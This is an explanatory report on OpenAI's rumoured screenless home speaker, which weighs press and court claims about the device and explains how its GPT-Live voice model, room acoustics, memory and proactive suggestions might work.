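# OpenAI's first consumer device, a screenless speaker meant as a companion

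## What has been reported about OpenAI's first device, and how firm is it?

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, has been developing hardware since 2025. According to press reports, its first consumer device will be a small portable speaker with a camera, moving parts and no screen, intended as a humanlike companion in the home. OpenAI has not announced any such product. Most of what is known comes from unnamed people who spoke to journalists, and a smaller part comes from documents OpenAI has filed in two lawsuits.

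A smart speaker is a loudspeaker with microphones that uses an online assistant to answer spoken requests, such as for a song or a timer. Amazon's Echo, on sale since 2014, is the familiar example. An AI companion is an AI system designed or used for a continuing, personal relationship and not only for tasks. If the reports are right, OpenAI's device would be a smart speaker with some traits of an AI companion, though they don't specify how closely it would resemble each.

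OpenAI's hardware work took shape on 21 May 2025, when the company announced that it would buy io Products, a start-up co-founded by Jony Ive, for $6.5 billion. Ive used to run design at Apple and helped to design the original iPhone. *OpenAI's hiring of legendary former Apple design boss Jony Ive* (Kopytoff, Kahn and Oreskovic, 2025) presented the deal as an attempt to create the next one. Ive's design studio, LoveFrom, remained independent and supplies designs that OpenAI's engineers have to turn into products. Some OpenAI employees have complained that the studio is secretive and slow to revise its work, according to MacRumors' *Jony Ive's First OpenAI Device Will Be Smart Speaker With Camera* (2026).

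### The Bloomberg reports of July and August 2026

Bloomberg published the fullest description on 14 July 2026, citing people familiar with the project. An OpenAI spokesperson declined to comment. The most detailed retelling, The Next Web's *OpenAI’s first Jony Ive device is a screen-free speaker*, describes a device with no display. It has a rechargeable battery, so its owner can carry it from the laundry room to the kitchen and later leave it in a bedroom to play music. A camera and other sensors take in its surroundings. Some mechanical parts can move on their own, and OpenAI wants them to make the device seem alive.

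Most of the reported functions are ordinary for a smart speaker. The device would control smart-home appliances, play media, answer questions, respond to messages and give access to the rest of ChatGPT. It would use a more advanced version of GPT-Live for conversation. GPT-Live, the ChatGPT voice mode released that month, can listen and speak at the same time.

The device would use personal information such as emails to learn about its owner, and it would become more personalised with use. OpenAI also wants it to speak or act without being asked, for example by offering information. Bloomberg's sources said the company planned to unveil the speaker in 2026 and sell it in 2027. Horne (2026) noted the same day, in *OpenAI's first hardware device sounds half-speaker, half-robot*, that this schedule could change.

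A second Bloomberg report, again from unnamed sources, described the device itself on 6 August. The speaker would be shaped like a doughnut and the size of a hockey puck (about 7.6 centimetres across and 2.5 thick), and would probably cost between $300 and $400, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Aims to Redefine Smart Speakers With First AI Device* (2026). The body would be made of high-quality metal. Lights would come on when the device was listening, and the moving parts would show when it was responding, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's mysterious ChatGPT device is a $300+ doughnut-shaped smart speaker* (2026). In October, Bloomberg again described a doughnut-shaped smart speaker costing more than $300, in an article reprinted by Claims Journal, *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026).

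Dozens of headlines can make these details look better established than they are. Within about a day of Bloomberg's July report, *OpenAI's first device will reportedly be a 'humanlike' rechargeable speaker* (Moon, 2026) appeared in Engadget, and *OpenAI’s first hardware product sounds more like a companion than a speaker* (Mirchandani, 2026) appeared in Digital Trends. Android Authority and The Next Web ran their own versions. All four relied on Bloomberg for their description of the device, so they don't independently confirm it.

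### How the description changed

The earliest account is more than a year older, and it describes something that does not sound much like a speaker. On the day of the io purchase, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the plans with staff on a call, a record of which The Wall Street Journal reviewed. MacRumors' *Details Leak About Jony Ive's OpenAI Device Set for 2026 Release* describes a "third core device" that would fit in a pocket or sit on a desk beside a laptop and a phone. It would have no screen and would be aware of its user's surroundings and life. Altman told staff that it would not be a phone or glasses, and that he had tried one of Ive's prototypes at home. Quartz, citing the Journal's story, reported that OpenAI then aimed to ship its first device by the end of 2026.

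Altman and Ive said more in public in November 2025, when Laurene Powell Jobs, the founder of Emerson Collective, interviewed them on stage. Altman said that the first prototypes were ready and that the device would come out in less than two years. He compared using current technology to walking through Times Square, and using the new device to sitting in a cabin by a lake. He also promised "incredible contextual awareness of your whole life". These remarks did not make clear what the device was, and *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s first device is iPhone-level revolutionary* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported afterwards that it was still unclear whether it would even have a screen.

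Around that time, Altman mentioned an earlier prototype that had excited the team but had never made him want to "take a bite out of it", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI's "secret" new device is coming. Here's what we know so far*. There has therefore been more than one design, so a source who accurately described a prototype could be wrong about the product a year later.

In January 2026, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said at Davos that the company was "on track" to unveil its first device in the second half of the year. According to Axios' *OpenAI aims to debut first device in 2026*, he called this the "most likely" timing, would not say whether the device was a pin, an earpiece or something else, and did not promise that it would go on sale in 2026. Axios reported in a follow-up article that week that the device was "scheduled to be released" in the second half of 2026,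 which is more than Lehane had committed to.

Rumours described other devices. One was a pair of earbuds code-named "Sweetpea", perhaps worn behind the ear, and another was a screenless pen called "Gumdrop", about the size of an iPod shuffle. Earbuds are unlikely to be the first device because, as TechSpot noted, OpenAI's court filings described the Ive-designed device as neither wearable nor in-ear. The rumours could still be true, since OpenAI has several products in development.

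The first firm date came from a court case in February. An audio start-up called iyO had sued OpenAI over the name "io", which sounds the same as its own. Peter Welinder, an OpenAI vice president, told the court that the company would not use "io" to name or sell its AI hardware, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Drops ‘io’ Branding for Planned AI Hardware*, which cites Wired's report on the case. OpenAI also said that its first device would not ship to customers before the end of February 2027. It had not yet made any packaging or marketing materials, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI's Jony Ive-Designed Device Delayed to 2027* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI's first AI device won't arrive until 2027* notes that a fake Super Bowl advertisement was circulating that same weekend.

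The Information, a technology news site, first reported on the speaker later that month, and MacRumors summarised the report on 20 February. According to the report, the device would have a camera and learn about its users and their surroundings. It would recognise faces, similarly to Apple's Face ID, and let users make purchases. OpenAI had told employees in an internal presentation that the speaker would observe users and suggest actions to help them reach their goals, such as going to bed early before a morning meeting. It would cost $200 to $300 and launch in February 2027 at the earliest. OpenAI was also studying a lamp and glasses, but they would not be ready until 2028 or later.

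The Information and Bloomberg agree that the device is a speaker with a camera and an assistant that learns about its owner and makes suggestions, and that it will not go on sale before 2027. They disagree on price, with one range starting where the other ends. The facial recognition and purchasing features appear in neither The Next Web's summary of the July report nor TechSpot's summary of the August one. OpenAI may have dropped them, or Bloomberg's sources may not have mentioned them.

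### Sorting the claims

The table groups the main claims by source. It lists the May 2025 staff call under "Leaks and unnamed sources" because OpenAI did not mean to publish it, though the call is better evidence than an anonymous description, since the Journal could check Altman's words.

| Origin | Claim | Who made it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, in public | First prototypes exist; release in less than two years | Altman, November 2025 (Quiroz-Gutierrez) |
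| OpenAI, in public | The device will be simple, calm and aware of the user's life | Altman, November 2025 (Quiroz-Gutierrez) |
| OpenAI, in public | Unveiling "most likely" in the second half of 2026, with no promise of sale that year | Lehane, January 2026 (Axios) |
| OpenAI, in court | No shipping before the end of February 2027 | Filing in the iyO case, February 2026 (MacRumors) |
| OpenAI, in court | The product will not carry the name "io" | Welinder, February 2026 (TechRepublic) |
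| OpenAI, in court | The Ive-designed device is neither wearable nor in-ear | Court filings (TechSpot) |
| OpenAI, in court | It is "entirely new and different from anything at Apple" | Motion in the Apple case, August 2026 (PYMNTS) |
| OpenAI, in court | A "new family of devices designed for the AI era" is in development | Filing in the Apple case, October 2026 (Claims Journal) |
| Leaks and unnamed sources | Pocket-sized, screenless "third core device" | Altman to staff, via The Wall Street Journal, May 2025 (MacRumors) |
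| Leaks and unnamed sources | Earbuds ("Sweetpea") or a pen ("Gumdrop") | Various reports, by January 2026 (Axios) |
| Leaks and unnamed sources | Speaker with camera, facial recognition and purchases, at $200 to $300 | The Information, February 2026 (MacRumors) |
| Leaks and unnamed sources | No screen; battery, camera, moving parts, use of emails, smart-home control; unveiling in 2026, sale in 2027 | Bloomberg, July 2026 (The Next Web) |
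| Leaks and unnamed sources | Doughnut shape, hockey-puck size, metal body, lights, $300 to $400 | Bloomberg, August 2026 (PYMNTS, TechSpot) |
| Inference by other outlets | The pocket-sized device of 2025 and the speaker are the same product | February 2026 (MacRumors) |
| Inference by other outlets | The device is partly a robot | July 2026 (Horne) |

The statements in court deserve the most trust, because a company that misleads a judge risks penalties, but they are narrow. OpenAI used them mostly to establish that the device is not an earpiece, is not called "io" and is not like anything at Apple. It did not call the device a speaker in any of the public or court statements above. A later filing, from October, suggests that the work is well past the sketching stage. In it, OpenAI accused a former employee of sending confidential files about at least one unreleased device, including images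 of the hardware, manufacturing data and supplier information, to personal accounts. OpenAI did not identify the device.

The best-supported unofficial claim is that the product is a speaker with a camera, which two newsrooms reported five months apart. Their sources may have overlapped, but outsiders can't tell. Only Bloomberg has reported the doughnut shape, the moving parts and the use of emails. It has repeated some of these details, which shows that its reporters still believe them but doesn't independently confirm them.

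Combining reports creates new errors. MacRumors' July roundup, *OpenAI's First Devices*, combined Bloomberg's description of the speaker with The Information's older price of $200 to $300, giving readers no sign that the two came from different sources. Three weeks later, Bloomberg reported a higher price. The roundup also listed the speaker as "expected in early 2027", but OpenAI had told the court only that it would not ship before the end of February, which is compatible with a launch the following autumn.

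### Does the speaker move around by itself?

Some articles went further and described a device that moves from place to place. Mitchell (2026), in *OpenAI's First Device Is a Screenless Smart Speaker That Moves*, told readers to imagine an AI presence that can "physically follow you as you chat", and wrote that the speaker "can reposition itself". Mitchell cited Android Authority's "half-speaker, half-robot" headline in support, but conceded that Bloomberg had not explained how the device moves.

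Bloomberg reported that a person can carry the speaker from room to room, because it is small and has a battery, and that some of its parts can move. The August report added that those parts move when the device responds. Neither report, as other outlets relayed them, mentions wheels, legs or any other means of crossing a room, so it is a misreading to say that the speaker travels around the home by itself. The web address of Bloomberg's July story contains the phrase "moveable screenless speaker", and a hurried reader could easily take "moveable" to mean that the speaker moves itself. Below its robot headline, Android Authority's summary correctly described a smart speaker that someone "can" move around the home.

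The same news coverage also mentions a robotic product from Apple, which may have added to the confusion. Apple is reportedly working on a home display mounted on a robotic arm that turns as its user talks to it. The Next Web reported that OpenAI has also shown interest in home robotics, but as a possibility for later, not as a feature of the speaker.

### Companion or computer?

Altman was using the word "companion" before the July headlines. In a May 2025 talk, he laid out plans to ship 100 million AI "companions", according to *What Altman Told OpenAI About the Secret Device With Jony Ive* (Jin, 2025) in The Wall Street Journal. He seems to have meant a device that goes along with its owner through the day and senses what is happening around it, roughly as a phone does.

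By July 2026 the meaning of "companion" had shifted. Bloomberg's sources described a humanlike companion with a personality, and Mirchandani's headline for Digital Trends set "companion" against "speaker" as though the device had to be one or the other. The headline was a journalist's judgement about Bloomberg's reporting and added no new information about what OpenAI intends.

According to the same reporting, people inside the company call the product the first computer built for AI, not a speaker or a companion, and say its purpose is to make busy people more productive. OpenAI apparently does not regard Apple's HomePod as a comparable product. This internal description also comes from unnamed sources, so it should not count as an official correction of the word "companion". On stage in November 2025, Ive said he loves sophisticated products that people use almost without thought, because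 "they're just tools", but he was talking about products in general.

The two descriptions can both be accurate. In an example from OpenAI's internal presentation, the device suggests an early night before a morning meeting, as a good calendar app or a housemate might. Its listed functions are those of a smart speaker with better software. The case for calling it an AI companion rests on its personality, lifelike movement and growing familiarity with one person, and OpenAI has said least on the record about these features.

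### The keypad that shipped first

OpenAI's first hardware product is the Codex Micro rather than the speaker. It is a $230 miniature keypad, already on sale, for controlling Codex, OpenAI's coding agent (an AI system that writes and edits software for a programmer). OpenAI made it with Work Louder, a small keyboard company, and it reached customers the day after Bloomberg's July report.

Reporters still call the speaker OpenAI's first consumer device because the keypad is an accessory for software developers, while the speaker would be the company's first product for the general public and the first to come out of the io purchase. OpenAI has not said why the keypad came out sooner, but it is probably because a set of keys that sends commands to existing software is much simpler to build than a battery-powered speaker with a camera and moving parts, and Work Louder already knew how to make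 keyboards.

OpenAI's plans after the speaker are less settled. Bloomberg's sources described roughly five products in development and a long-term aim to replace the smartphone. The supply-chain analyst Ming-Chi Kuo expects mass production of an OpenAI phone in the first half of 2027, according to the MacRumors roundup. If Kuo is right, the phone could arrive soon after the speaker.

### Where things stood in early December 2026

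No report of an unveiling had appeared by early December 2026. DevDay, OpenAI's developer conference on 29 September, was an obvious occasion for one. According to *‘We now have an AI research intern’* (Constantin, 2026), Altman used the keynote to present always-on software agents called dots, a cheaper model and a $500 subscription plan. The speaker was not among the launches in that account, though Altman teased hardware in a CNBC interview the same day.

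Since then, more news about the device has come from court cases than from OpenAI's marketing. AppleInsider's *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information* (2026) reports that Apple sued OpenAI in July over alleged theft of trade secrets (valuable business information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret), and that the judge ordered OpenAI in late October to hand over more information. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s ‘io’ Move Is ‘Red Flag’ in Trademark Suit, Judge Says* (2026) reports that in the older dispute over the name, a different judge asked in April why OpenAI wanted to delay a hearing until January 2027, about a month before the hardware might launch, by the company's account.

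Lehane's timeline puts the unveiling no later than 31 December. OpenAI could miss that date without contradicting what it told the court, because the February 2027 date only rules out selling the device earlier.

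## How would it hold a spoken conversation?

A speaker without a screen depends on speech for nearly everything it does. OpenAI has published a good deal about GPT-Live, the ChatGPT voice mode that the device would reportedly build on, but nothing about how a speaker would use it. Any account of how the device would converse is therefore inferred from GPT-Live as people now use it on phones and computers.

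### Why ordinary voice assistants feel slow

A conventional smart speaker handles a request in stages. A small program on the device listens all the time for a wake word, such as "Alexa". When it detects one, the device sends the sound that follows to a server. There a turn detector waits for a silence long enough to suggest the user has finished. Speech recognition software turns the recording into text, a language model writes a reply, and a speech synthesiser reads it aloud. The original ChatGPT voice mode chained these last three steps, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026).

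Each stage adds a delay except the wake word, which comes before the request. The figures below are round numbers for illustration and don't describe any particular product.

| Stage | Illustrative delay after the user stops talking |
|---|---|
| Waiting to be sure that the user has finished | 500 milliseconds |
| Completing the transcript | 150 milliseconds |
| Producing the first words of a reply | 400 milliseconds |
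| Turning those words into sound | 150 milliseconds |
| Sending data over the network | 100 milliseconds |
| Total | 1,300 milliseconds |

People answer much faster. Tanya Stivers and colleagues (2009) timed answers to yes-or-no questions in ten languages and found an average gap of about 200 milliseconds, ranging from almost nothing in Japanese to just under half a second in Danish. The assistant in the table takes more than six times as long as the overall average, and its wait for silence alone is more than twice that average. Faster models can't shorten that wait. People answer so quickly because they predict where a sentence will end and prepare their answer while the other person is still talking.

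Shortening the wait can make the detector cut the user off, but if it triggers too late, the reply drags. Uberti and Malkani (2026), who work on GPT-Live at OpenAI, explain this trade-off in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*. The company's previous voice system, Advanced Voice Mode, replaced the chain of three models with a single one that took in and produced sound directly. This saved time and preserved cues such as tone, which a transcript loses. But the model still could not start replying until a detector registered that the user was done, so a thoughtful pause or a passing noise could set off a reply.

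### Listening and speaking at once

A full-duplex model does not use such a detector. The best-documented early example is Moshi, which Kyutai, a non-profit laboratory in Paris, released openly in 2024. Moshi treats a conversation as two parallel streams of sound, one for the user and one for itself. A compression program called Mimi cuts each stream into 80-millisecond frames and represents each frame as a few numerical codes. At each step, the model takes in the user's newest frame and generates the next frame of its own stream. When the model is not speaking, the frame it generates contains silence.

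This design needs no special handling for interruptions because both streams can contain speech at once. Moshi also generates the text of its words slightly before the sound, which makes its speech more coherent. Its theoretical minimum delay is 160 milliseconds. Collecting a frame takes 80 milliseconds, and the model adds another 80 because it produces the finer details of a sound one step after its basic content. Kyutai measured about 200 milliseconds in practice, close to the human average.

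In Full-Duplex-Bench, a set of tests for spoken turn-taking built by Guan-Ting Lin and colleagues (2025), Moshi replied quickly but also started talking nearly every time the speaker paused before finishing. Moshi was also small for a language model, with about seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned), so it held much less knowledge than the best text models of the time.

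### What OpenAI has said about GPT-Live

OpenAI released GPT-Live on 8 July 2026 in two versions, GPT-Live-1 for paying users and GPT-Live-1 mini for free ones. The company sees it as a step towards voice becoming the main way people use AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI bets voice will become AI's primary interface with new models* (2026). The model chooses many times per second whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or use a tool. It can say "mhmm" while someone talks, stay silent on request and translate live.

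To make up for the limits of a fast voice model, OpenAI paired it with a slower, more capable one. GPT-Live passes questions that need a web search or careful reasoning to a text model, initially GPT-5.5, and keeps talking until the answer comes back. To shorten that wait, according to Uberti and Malkani, a server starts a session with the text model when a call begins and loads the conversation so far. That way, the model has already processed the background when the first hard question arrives. Sound travels on a separate path, so a slow search doesn't make the voice stutter.

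Some of the engineers' other changes would matter for a speaker that its owner carries around the house. If data arrives late, the system stretches the sound slightly to cover the gap, then plays a little faster to catch up. The engineers also cut the exchanges needed to open a connection from six round trips to one. If each round trip took 50 milliseconds, that would save a quarter of a second before the model could begin processing speech. Distance from the server still adds delay. OpenAI found this when it secretly ran GPT-Live alongside Advanced Voice Mode on a share of real calls, without letting users hear the new model.

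The current version, GPT-Live-1.1, reached ChatGPT's Plus and Pro subscribers on 15 October and outside developers on 19 November, according to *OpenAI開放GPT-Live-1.1語音模型 AI能邊聊天邊處理任務* (2026), an article in Taiwan's Liberty Times (自由時報). It improves pronunciation, the recognition of letters and numbers, and the consistency of the voice when a speaker changes language. Language had been a weak point at launch. eWeek's *GPT-Live Explained* reports that in a live demonstration, the assistant spoke Hindi with a heavy American accent and bookish phrasing. It also says OpenAI insists that GPT-Live is an assistant and not a companion, which is hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's description of the speaker as a companion.

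OpenAI doesn't give the model's size or the length of its time step in its launch post, its engineering post or the July system card (a document on a model's safety tests). Uberti and Malkani promise "sub-second responsiveness", which could mean anything from 200 to 999 milliseconds, but give no measured figure. OpenAI also hasn't said how a more advanced version for the speaker would differ, or whether any of it would run on the device.

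### How well does it take turns?

OpenAI's launch tests mostly compared GPT-Live with the company's older Advanced Voice Mode. People held matched conversations of five to ten minutes with both systems and strongly preferred GPT-Live for its flow, handling of interruptions and naturalness. OpenAI also reported large gains on GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions, and on BrowseComp, which tests the ability to find obscure information online. Those gains are probably due in large part to GPT-5.5, which works in the background and makes the answers significantly better, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT can now listen and talk at the same time*. They are weak evidence of whether the voice model stops talking at the right time.

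Better evidence on that point came in September, in OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026). (An API lets developers build a model into their own products.) GPT-Live-1 scored 30 percentage points higher on Full-Duplex-Bench than GPT-Realtime-2.1, another OpenAI voice model. The company reported that the model replies much faster once a user finishes speaking. The tests also cover pauses, interruptions, listeners' murmurs, background speech and remarks meant for somebody else, which are roughly the problems a speaker would face in a kitchen.

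Speak, a company that makes a language tutor, found that GPT-Live-1 interrupted learners almost 80% less often than earlier turn-based systems. Language learners hesitate a lot, which makes it hard to avoid interrupting them. However, this is an early result from a customer that OpenAI chose to quote, and it comes from lessons, which normally have one student rather than a group. GPT-Live-1 also ranked first on Tau3, a benchmark of spoken customer-service tasks, when OpenAI paired it with GPT-6 Astra. As with GPQA, that result is for the two models together.

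### An exchange in a kitchen

Suppose Maya asks a speaker, "How long should I boil", pauses for 800 milliseconds to look in the fridge, and adds, "six eggs?" The speaker starts to explain how to hard-boil them. Maya murmurs "mm-hm", then interrupts to say she wants them soft. Her brother Tom walks in and asks her, "Shall I set a timer for ten minutes?"

The staged assistant mishandles the pause because its detector waits only 500 milliseconds, so it submits Maya's question before she has mentioned eggs. Raising the wait to a full second would delay every reply by half a second, to 1.8 seconds after she stops talking. Her murmur causes more trouble. If any sound from the user stops the reply, "mm-hm" silences the assistant in mid-sentence, and if only the wake word stops it, Maya has to say it again to correct the order. The old design does well with Tom. He hasn't said the wake word, so the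 assistant ignores him unless it is still listening for a follow-up from Maya. In that case it may combine their words into one request and set a timer for ten minutes.

Advanced Voice Mode would answer faster and sound more natural, and it could pick up from Maya's tone that she was not finished. But this would not help her, because a silence detector still controls when the model can start speaking.

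A full-duplex model has a good chance of getting Maya's part right. It can stay silent through the pause, keep talking through the murmur and adjust its answer when she asks for soft eggs. If it had already sent the original question to a slower model, it would have to discard or adapt that model's answer when it arrived. Tom's question is harder because it is a well-formed request for something the device can do, and nothing in the words shows that he is talking to Maya.

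OpenAI acknowledges this weakness in its help page *ChatGPT Voice*. The company designed the mode mainly for one-on-one conversation, and the mode may respond when people are speaking to each other. Long pauses and background speech can trigger a response even after a user has asked it to wait. In the September release, however, OpenAI invited people trying the demonstration to talk briefly to someone nearby and then continue, so the model probably copes with a short aside more often than the help page might suggest, but OpenAI does not promise that it will.

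### What a room adds

A speaker on a worktop may be three metres from the person talking and next to a running tap, whereas a phone is usually close to one person's mouth. The loudest sound reaching the speaker's microphones is often its own voice.

A device removes that voice with echo cancellation. It already has the signal *x* that it is sending to its loudspeaker. The microphone picks up the user's voice *v*, other noise *n*, and an echo of *x* altered by the loudspeaker, the walls and the furniture. The total is *m* = *v* + *h* ∗ *x* + *n*, where *h* describes these changes and ∗ is the operation that applies them to *x*. The device estimates *h*, calculates the expected echo and subtracts it from *m*.

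The estimate is hardest to keep accurate when the user and the device talk at the same time, which full-duplex conversation encourages. It also goes out of date whenever the path of the sound changes, as it would if someone carried the speaker to another room. The moving parts that Bloomberg described might change the path too, and their motors could add noise. A staged assistant can avoid much of the problem by listening only for its wake word while it speaks. In a full-duplex model, leftover echo can resemble a person interrupting and cause the model to stop talking. The help page recommends headphones to people who have unwanted interruptions, which would remove the echo but leave the device's loudspeaker unused.

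Separating two people who talk at once is also difficult. Several microphones can help, because a voice from the left reaches the left microphone first. But sound crosses a body the size of a hockey puck in about 0.2 milliseconds, so the differences in arrival time give only a rough sense of direction, especially for low voices. Nobody has reported how many microphones the device has. Uberti and Malkani describe a method for turning overlapping speech into a written record, which sorts it into messages from the user and from the assistant. In a household, the system would also need to tell one person from another.

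The reported camera might help the device tell who is talking to whom, since people often look at whatever they are addressing. GPT-Live can't yet do this by itself. ChatGPT's Live option accepts still images but not video, so users who want to share live video have to switch back to Advanced Voice Mode. 自由時報 reports that developers using GPT-Live-1.1 need a separate model to interpret pictures. The device's version would need either built-in vision or a second model fast enough to detect where Tom was looking before the reply began.

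A wake word would be the cheap solution, and the price list suggests that OpenAI will keep one or something like it. Developers pay $0.05 a minute for GPT-Live-1.1, or $0.02 in a standby mode that begins after 5 to 60 seconds of silence and ends when somebody speaks. At that lower rate, a connection left open all day would cost $28.80. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower than its prices, but a small detector on the device would still be far cheaper than a permanent connection. (When the device should speak unprompted is a separate problem.)

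### Safeguards that assume a screen

GPT-Live's safety checks run during the conversation. When they detect possibly unsafe content, the system can steer or interrupt the reply, play a spoken warning, show sources of help in text, or end the call, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026). OpenAI tested the models on difficult recordings that users had agreed to share and on artificial prompts written to probe its rules. The table gives selected scores for the paid version, with 1.00 the highest possible.

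| Topic | Real recordings: Advanced Voice Mode | Real recordings: GPT-Live-1 | Artificial prompts: Advanced Voice Mode | Artificial prompts: GPT-Live-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |

The drop in the emotional reliance score was not statistically significant, but it still deserves attention in a model that may power a companion. OpenAI built the set of real recordings around cases that the older models handled badly, which should have made it easy for a newer model to score better. OpenAI also warns that good results on artificial prompts may not carry over to real use, where conversations run longer and people push more persistently. These scores are for the July models, and OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page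 lists a separate system card for GPT-Live-1.1.

Some of the protections would need redesigning for the speaker, which can't display text with a helpline number. Users also have to confirm on screen any GPT-Live action that requires approval through a connected app, because OpenAI does not currently accept spoken approval. If Maya asked the speaker to send a message while her hands were covered in flour, under the present rules she might have to wash them and find her phone before it went out.

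## How would it learn about its owner and act without being asked?

Conventional smart speakers wait for a command. OpenAI reportedly wants its speaker to know its owner well enough to anticipate needs and raise them first. That would make it a proactive assistant, one that speaks or acts without being asked. According to MacRumors, Altman and Ive said in November 2025 that the device would be "peaceful" and an "active participant" without being annoying.

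OpenAI hasn't explained how the speaker would learn about its owner or act without being asked. It has published a fair amount about ChatGPT's memory and about Pulse, an earlier attempt at proactive help that it has since withdrawn. Those products and the research on similar assistants are the best available guide to the speaker, though OpenAI may well build something different.

### The parts it would need

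Suppose Maya puts a pan of milk on the hob and goes into the hall to take a call. To warn her in time, a device has to notice the pan, through its camera or the sound of the milk. It also has to work out who is at home and whether anything it hears people say is meant for it, as with Tom's question about the timer. Telling whether speech is meant for the device is an entry-level problem for home assistants, according to *Reject or Not?* (2025), a study of voice control in smart homes.

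The device also needs a long-term memory, which might record that Maya hates interruptions during work calls. It then has to retrieve that fact when it matters, out of the thousands it may have stored. Finally, it needs a rule for deciding whether to speak. If each of these five steps worked 95% of the time and their errors were independent, the whole chain would work about 77% of the time.

ChatGPT already has a memory and a way to search it. The first version, from April 2024, mostly saved things that users told it to remember. A year later OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that reads past chats and writes its own notes. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a more capable version, released in June 2026, that also revises its notes as time passes. For example, a note that someone is going to Singapore in July should later become a note that they went.

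Besides chats, ChatGPT can draw on files, standing instructions from the user and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. Users have also been able to connect Apple's iCloud Mail and Calendar since 27 October 2026, according to OpenAI's *Release notes*. ChatGPT looks for personal context when it is likely to improve the answer, rather than searching all these sources for every reply.

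This works because a question gives the system something to search for. A speaker that starts the conversation has no question to work from, so it would presumably have to use the scene in the room, the time of day or a new email as its cue.

### What OpenAI learned from Pulse

OpenAI has tried proactive help before. *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025) announced a feature that did research overnight, based on a user's chats and feedback, and presented the results the next morning as a short set of cards. Users could connect Gmail and Google Calendar, both off by default, and might then get a draft agenda for a meeting or a reminder to buy a birthday present. OpenAI warned that some suggestions would be unhelpful, such as tips for a project the user had already finished.

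Fidji Simo, an OpenAI executive, presented Pulse in *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI* as a first step towards giving everyone the kind of support that only the wealthiest can afford. She noted that the average American household spends nearly 20 hours a week on domestic work, logistics and errands. A speaker in the kitchen would be where much of that work happens.

OpenAI retired Pulse in June 2026, while it was still available only to subscribers on the expensive Pro plan, and replaced it with scheduled tasks. Users can ask for a daily briefing or set up a task that monitors the web or their connected apps, as Engadget's *ChatGPT now has a hub for scheduled tasks* (2026) reported. OpenAI says on its help page *ChatGPT Pulse* that proactive features had proved most useful when they were personal, led to action and let the user steer. ChatGPT now works unprompted mainly on jobs that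 users have set, which gives them more of the initiative. The speaker could easily start out the same way.

Pulse also avoided the hardest part of the problem, which is choosing when to speak. Its cards waited on a phone until the user chose to look, whereas everyone in the room hears a spoken remark immediately. At Pulse's launch, OpenAI said it was exploring ways to deliver help at the right moments during the day, such as just before a meeting. A speaker would have to get that timing right from the start.

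### When is it worth speaking?

The usual way of framing the decision to act without being asked is older than smart speakers. Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that read incoming email and offered to open the calendar when a message seemed to propose a meeting. After training on about 1,000 messages, LookOut estimated the probability that its user wanted this help and compared the expected value of acting with that of doing nothing.

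Call the probability that help is wanted *p*. Let *B* be the benefit of speaking, compared with staying silent, when the owner does want help. Let *C* be the cost of speaking when the owner does not. Speaking is worthwhile when

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as *p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

Horvitz wrote the rule with four values, one for each combination of whether the system acts and whether the user wants help. *B* and *C* are differences between those values. The fraction on the right is a threshold that depends only on how bad one kind of mistake is compared with the other.

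A needless warning about Maya's milk irritates her for a second, while a useful one saves the pan and perhaps prevents a fire. If *B* is 20 and *C* is 1, the device should speak whenever it estimates more than about a 5% chance that she would want to know.

Suppose a clinic emails to move Maya's appointment. She would quite like to hear about it, so *B* is 2. If she is alone, the harm from an unwanted announcement is again 1. If she has guests, the announcement reveals something private, and the harm might be 30. The figures are invented, but they show how far the threshold can move for the same message.

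| Situation | *B* | *C* | Speak if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk about to boil over | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| Clinic's email, Maya alone | 2 | 1 | 33% |
| Clinic's email, 10% chance that a guest can hear | 2 | 3.9 | 66% |
| Clinic's email, guests in the room | 2 | 30 | 94% |

In the third row, *C* is the average loss given a 10% chance of losing 30 and a 90% chance of losing 1. Even slight doubt about who is listening doubles the threshold, so a device that can't reliably detect a visitor should keep quiet about most private matters. Guests at the table also greatly lower *p*, the chance that Maya wants to hear the news aloud at that moment.

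Horvitz pointed out that an unwanted interruption does more harm when a person is absorbed in something else, which raises the threshold for acting unasked. The threshold falls when the user is in a hurry, because missing a chance to help then does more harm.

When LookOut was only moderately confident, it could also ask the user first, and if nobody answered, it made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. A speaker could do something similar with a soft light. Suppose that in front of guests, a light has a value of 1.5 to Maya if she wants the news and −0.5 if she doesn't. The device should then light up once *p* passes 25%, and announce the email aloud only above about 98%. The lights and moving parts that Bloomberg's sources described would suit this purpose, but nobody has reported that OpenAI plans to use them this way.

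The arithmetic is easy. Estimating *p* is much harder, and so is deciding whether to speak now or in five minutes.

### How often do current systems get it wrong?

Xu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *From Reactive to Proactive*, tested whether voice models step in at the right times. They built 1,182 synthetic recordings, about half of which called for the model to speak. In some, a speaker contradicted information on their own phone. In others, the user had asked the model to react to a certain topic or sound, such as an alarm. The researchers tested four open models, three of them both with and without written reasoning before the answer.

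The table gives results for two of the models. "Caught" is the share of real occasions on which the model stepped in, and "false alarms" is the share of the other recordings in which it stepped in.

| Model | All tasks: caught | All tasks: false alarms | Sound task: caught | Sound task: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni | 68.7% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 40.0% |
| Qwen3-Omni with reasoning | 74.2% | 16.9% | 92.0% | 68.0% |
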